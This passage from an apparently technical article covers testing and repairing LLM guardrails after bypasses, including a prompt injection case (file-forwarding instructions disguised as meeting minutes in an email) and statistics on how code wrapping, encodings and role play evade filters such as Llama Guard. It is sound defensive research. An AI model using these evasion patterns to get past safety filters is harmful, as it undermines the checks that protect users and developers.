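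The estimates can be unreliable when the search learns as it goes, even if the attacker stays the same. In Böhme's 2018 experiments, they worked reasonably well for a fuzzer that builds on its earlier successes. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, concluded that estimators designed for purely random testing substantially understate the risk from such a fuzzer, because its chance of finding a given bug rises over time. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing when reaching the intended level of safety would take a run many times longer. Human attackers and adaptive programs also learn, so the 7% is probably too low for them as well.

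The estimate is still useful for managing a red team. If it drops from 7% to 0.5%, the same people using the same methods will probably find little new. The developer could then bring in different people, or give the current ones more information about the guardrail.

### What a test report should state

Readers need the following to judge a guardrail's scores:

- the version of the guardrail, its threshold, any instructions given to a judge, and the rule for what counts as a block
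- the harmless data used to set the threshold, and the false-positive rate on separate harmless data of the kind that the guardrail will meet in use, per request, conversation or task
- the detection rate at that threshold for each type and source of attack, with the number of attacks behind each figure
- how the tester obtained the attacks, how many are independent of one another, and a confidence interval that takes this into account
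- what the tester did to check whether any test items were in the guardrail's training data
- the expected share of attacks in real traffic, and the share of alarms that would then be real
- how many tries the attackers had, what feedback they received, and how often they succeeded without the guardrail
- which attacks in the threat model the suite doesn't cover

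## Updating the guardrail and its test suite after a bypass

When an attack gets past a deployed guardrail, the developer has to repair both the guardrail and the test suite, which probably contained nothing like the attack. A careless repair can raise the suite's score without improving the guardrail.

### From a bypass to new training examples

Suppose the office assistant's guardrail misses an email in which an instruction to forward files is disguised as meeting minutes. The developer first reproduces the miss with the same guardrail version, the same threshold and the full text of the email.

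The developer then makes two altered copies of the attack to find out what type it is. The first copy gives the instruction plainly. If the guardrail catches this copy, the disguise caused the miss, and the new training examples should put many different requests into the same disguise. If the guardrail also misses the plain copy, it doesn't detect this kind of harm, and the examples should express the harm in many different ways. The second copy keeps the minutes but makes the instruction harmless, and it becomes the first of the harmless examples.

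New examples don't help if the guardrail never receives the information it needs, as with the answer-only filter that Anthropic replaced.

The quickest repair is to add the exact email to both the training data and the suite. The guardrail will then pass the next test, but this isn't evidence that it can detect any other attack. A guardrail that had only memorised that email would also pass, as would a list of hashes of known attacks.

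*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early study led by Anthropic, measured how much extra examples help. The team took one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods and had a language model write 1,000 imitations per method, using other harmful requests. When they trained the input filter Llama Guard 2 only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. Training with the imitations reduced this to about 1.3%.

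The attacks in training and testing used different harmful requests, and the team set the threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same six methods, and by a factor of more than 15 on modified versions of the methods, such as a different cipher. These modified attacks were static. The harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, so the test may understate false alarms on prompts from other sources. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid repair is a poor defence where a single harmful answer could do great damage, since somebody has to see an attack succeed first.

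### Repairs at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a similar procedure in regular use. Once Sangfor's staff confirm a bypass, they describe it and collect at least 30 examples, which they keep out of the test set. Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. If the bypass is a new disguise, they apply it to stored requests from ten areas of harm and to harmless requests, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block everything that uses the disguise. If it is a new kind of harm, all the harmless examples are on the same subject as the harm, such as advice against gambling.

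The system drops many of the examples that the current guardrail already handles easily. It then retrains the guardrail from the original base model on all the examples kept so far, and tests it mostly on real traffic. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The repair worked for 14 of 15 threats. It failed for an attack in a less common language, one that the models generating the examples handle badly.

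Sangfor releases a new version if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on every earlier threat is no more than 5 points below the previous version's. These are the F1 scores for six threats, in order of repair:

| Threat | Before any repair | After its own repair | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
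| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The guardrail clearly kept its earlier skills, but the scores after repair may be slightly too high because the release rule relied on them. Two versions first scored 92.7 and 93.5 and received extra training until they passed. Sangfor also built separate test sets from published attacks for the three disguises. The newly repaired versions scored 94.0, 98.0 and 92.4 on these sets, a little lower but still far better than before.

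F1 also may not show whether a repair changed detection or false alarms. Before the role-play repair, the original guardrail caught 97.4% of harmful role plays but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. Afterwards the rates were 97.7% and 1.7%, so nearly all the improvement was in false alarms. Separate limits for the two rates are therefore better. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes such a rule, under which a new model ships only if its detection rate does not fall and its false positives stay within a set limit.

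A rule that allows a drop of 5 points per release is also risky, because the score on an old threat could fall 30 points over six releases without breaking it. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would prevent this.

### AdaptiveGuard and forgetting

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate the discovery of new attacks as well. They first ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts and on three transformed versions of each:

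| Form of the prompt | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 72% |
| Template of innocent-looking instructions | 50% |
| Wrapped in program code | 20% |
| Character encoding | 12% |

Their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, is a much smaller classifier that measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of its training data. A very unusual prompt triggers an update that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The team tested this on ten types of jailbreak, holding back 50 prompts of each type and updating on the others one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard updated the same way. The slowest cases took 38 and 44. When the team updated a single copy of AdaptiveGuard on all ten types in turn, it caught every held-back attack.

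The test included no harmless prompts in the same formats, so a guardrail that had learned to block every encoded message would have done just as well on the encoded attacks.

To check earlier skills, Yang and colleagues used 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them harmful. AdaptiveGuard's median F1 was 85% after light updates but 80% when they retrained all its weights, which they attribute to forgetting. There may be a simpler explanation. A guardrail that blocked all 954 prompts would have an F1 of

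2 × 640 / (640 + 954) = 80.3%,

assuming the usual definition, with harmful prompts as the class to detect. Full retraining gave between 80.0% and 80.1% for all ten attacks, so it may well have taught the guardrail to block almost everything. Even the 85% is less impressive beside this figure. Reporting the false-positive rate would have settled the question.

A guardrail that updates only when it sees unusual prompts also misses new harms in ordinary language. When Sangfor tested AdaptiveGuard on its two misinformation threats, neither triggered an update, and F1 stayed at 18.8 and 70.1. Sangfor finds such threats partly through customers' complaints. It also groups conversations whose meaning is far from the training data, and staff review any group of 30 or more.

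### Updating without retraining everything

A developer can avoid some forgetting by leaving the existing guardrail unchanged. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate filter for each new threat and freezing the others. The router that assigns prompts to filters still has to change, so the developer should retest old attacks in case the updated router sends them to the wrong filter.

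*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) turns reported mistakes into written rules, which an unchanged guardrail reads when a similar case comes up. On a fixed test set never used for updates, the average F1 over three benchmarks rose from 0.818 to 0.962. It still reached 0.917 when 20% of the reports were mislabeled.

The method resists bad reports because it ignores a broad rule until enough cases support it. If s cases support a rule and none contradict it, a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability (the lower 5% point, starting from no prior opinion) is

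0.05^(1/(s + 1)),

or 0.22 after one case and 0.76 after ten. The simulation reported every mistake the guardrail made, however. In real use, an attacker who gets through has no reason to report it, so the developer would hear more about false alarms than about missed attacks.

### Overfitting through repeated use

Developers can overfit to a test suite even if they never train the guardrail on it, by choosing releases according to their scores on it. Suppose they train 20 candidate guardrails, each of which catches 90% of attacks in general, and release the one that does best on 300 stored attacks. If the candidates' mistakes are independent, the winner will score about 93% on average, through luck.

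Using each score to design the next candidate can make this much worse. Suppose a developer tests 300 filters that guess at random on a suite of 300 prompts, reverses the decisions of every filter that scores below 50%, and combines all 300 by majority vote. The combined filter will get about 79% of the suite right but only 50% of any new prompts, which is no better than chance. The developer can do this without seeing a prompt or a label, so keeping the test items private doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting.

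In practice the effect is usually smaller. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose the best of several prompts for each of eleven language models and reported its score on the same questions they had used to choose it. These scores were on average about 1 to 3 points higher than those from a method that separates choosing from scoring, though part of the gap arose because the two methods choose prompts differently. They propose freezing the shortlist after tuning, then using some fresh items to choose a prompt from it and others to score that prompt.

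Heavy reuse of test sets is common. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). But reuse has often done less damage than one might expect. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and the competition site Kaggle, which found that rankings on heavily used test data held up well on fresh data.

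That is only partly reassuring for guardrails. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that absolute accuracy shifted on fresh images even though the ranking held, and a company needs to know how many attacks will get through as well as which guardrail is best. They also show that detailed results leak more information. In deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions each, the score gap between reused and fresh items averaged 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new record totals. It averaged 8.4 points when the attacker also saw scores by task for submissions that no earlier one had beaten on every task. (These are averages of each benchmark's 90th percentile, so most trials had smaller gaps.) It is unknown whether ordinary development causes anything similar, but a guardrail suite that reports every cell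 of a coverage table gives its developers a great deal of feedback.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found a way to use the same held-out data many times. The developer works freely on the training data, but only a program can read the held-out data. For each candidate, the program compares its scores on the two sets:

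- If the scores differ by less than a small threshold, such as one percentage point, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the candidate has not overfitted much.
- If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer can't work out the held-out score by testing candidates near the threshold. The developer learns very little about the held-out data as long as most candidates don't overfit.

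The formal guarantee requires too many examples to be practical for a guardrail suite. Suppose a developer wants 100 answers, all accurate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and a budget of ten. The theorem then requires about 55 million held-out examples. The bound in the proof is very conservative, and the method may work acceptably with far fewer examples, but then the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the same source as the held-out ones.

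Releasing less information is still a useful principle. *The Ladder* (2015), a study of competition leaderboards, applies it by publishing a new score only when that score clearly beats the previous best.

### Limited queries, rotation and retirement

A developer can apply the same principle by dividing the suite at random into three parts, keeping near-copies in the same part. The first part is open for everyday work, with full results for every type of attack. The second is only for release decisions, and the third stays sealed. Each candidate gets one run on the second part, someone outside the development team logs the run, and the developers learn only whether the candidate passed.

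After perhaps ten runs, or sooner if an item leaks, the tester adds the second part to the open one and uses the sealed part in its place. Before the switch, the tester can run the current guardrail on both the second part and the sealed part. Suppose it catches 95% of 500 attacks in the second part and 88% of 500 in the sealed part. If the attacks are independent, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Since the division was random, overfitting is the most likely explanation, and the tester should probably retire the next part after fewer runs.

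The testers then collect a new sealed part, which should include recent attacks.

### Regression and discovery sets

A suite needs a regression set for old problems and a separate set for new ones. The regression set contains attacks that the guardrail now stops and harmless prompts that it now allows. After the meeting-minutes repair, the developers add the original email to this set, along with variants they kept out of training and the harmless counterparts of those variants. They should leave existing items unchanged except to correct wrong labels, and every release should pass almost all the items.

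A score of 99% on this set doesn't estimate the detection rate on new attacks, because the developers kept working on the guardrail until it passed. OpenAI's saved hard prompts were also poor predictors of behaviour after release. A new version can introduce failures even if the total is unchanged. If two versions each pass 990 of 1,000 tests, the newer one may have fixed eight old failures and introduced eight new ones. The developer should read the new failures, since eight variants of one repaired bypass would suggest that the bypass works again.

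The discovery set contains attacks that the developers have not yet trained on, preferably from new people, new methods and recent incidents. It should keep changing, and a low score on it is acceptable. Once the developers have studied a miss and trained on its type, they should move that item to the regression set. If the guardrail catches nearly everything in the discovery set, the testers should look for harder attacks. The SecWest talk describes AI agents that keep generating new attacks for this purpose, though people have to sort through many false findings.

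### Comparing scores across suite versions

Every change to the suite makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. Suppose the developers replace 200 of 1,000 attacks with newly discovered ones, and run both the old and the new guardrail on both versions of the suite, with thresholds that give the same false-positive rate:

| | Old suite | New suite | The 800 shared attacks | The 200 new attacks |
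|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old guardrail | 94% | 81% | 94% | 29% |
| New guardrail | 95% | 88% | 95% | 60% |

The new guardrail is better on either suite, but anyone who saw only the two scores published at the time, 94% for the old guardrail and 88% for the new one, would conclude that detection had become worse. Sangfor scores every version, from the original to the sixth update, on the same test sets, so its versions can be compared directly. A developer should therefore keep old guardrails runnable, or at least store their decisions on each item, which allow a comparison on the attacks that both suites share.

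As in a replay, the 7-point gain on the new suite may overstate the new guardrail's improvement if the testers chose the 200 new attacks because those attacks got past the old guardrail. To compare the two fairly on new attacks, the testers should collect some without using either guardrail to select them, or spend equal effort attacking both.
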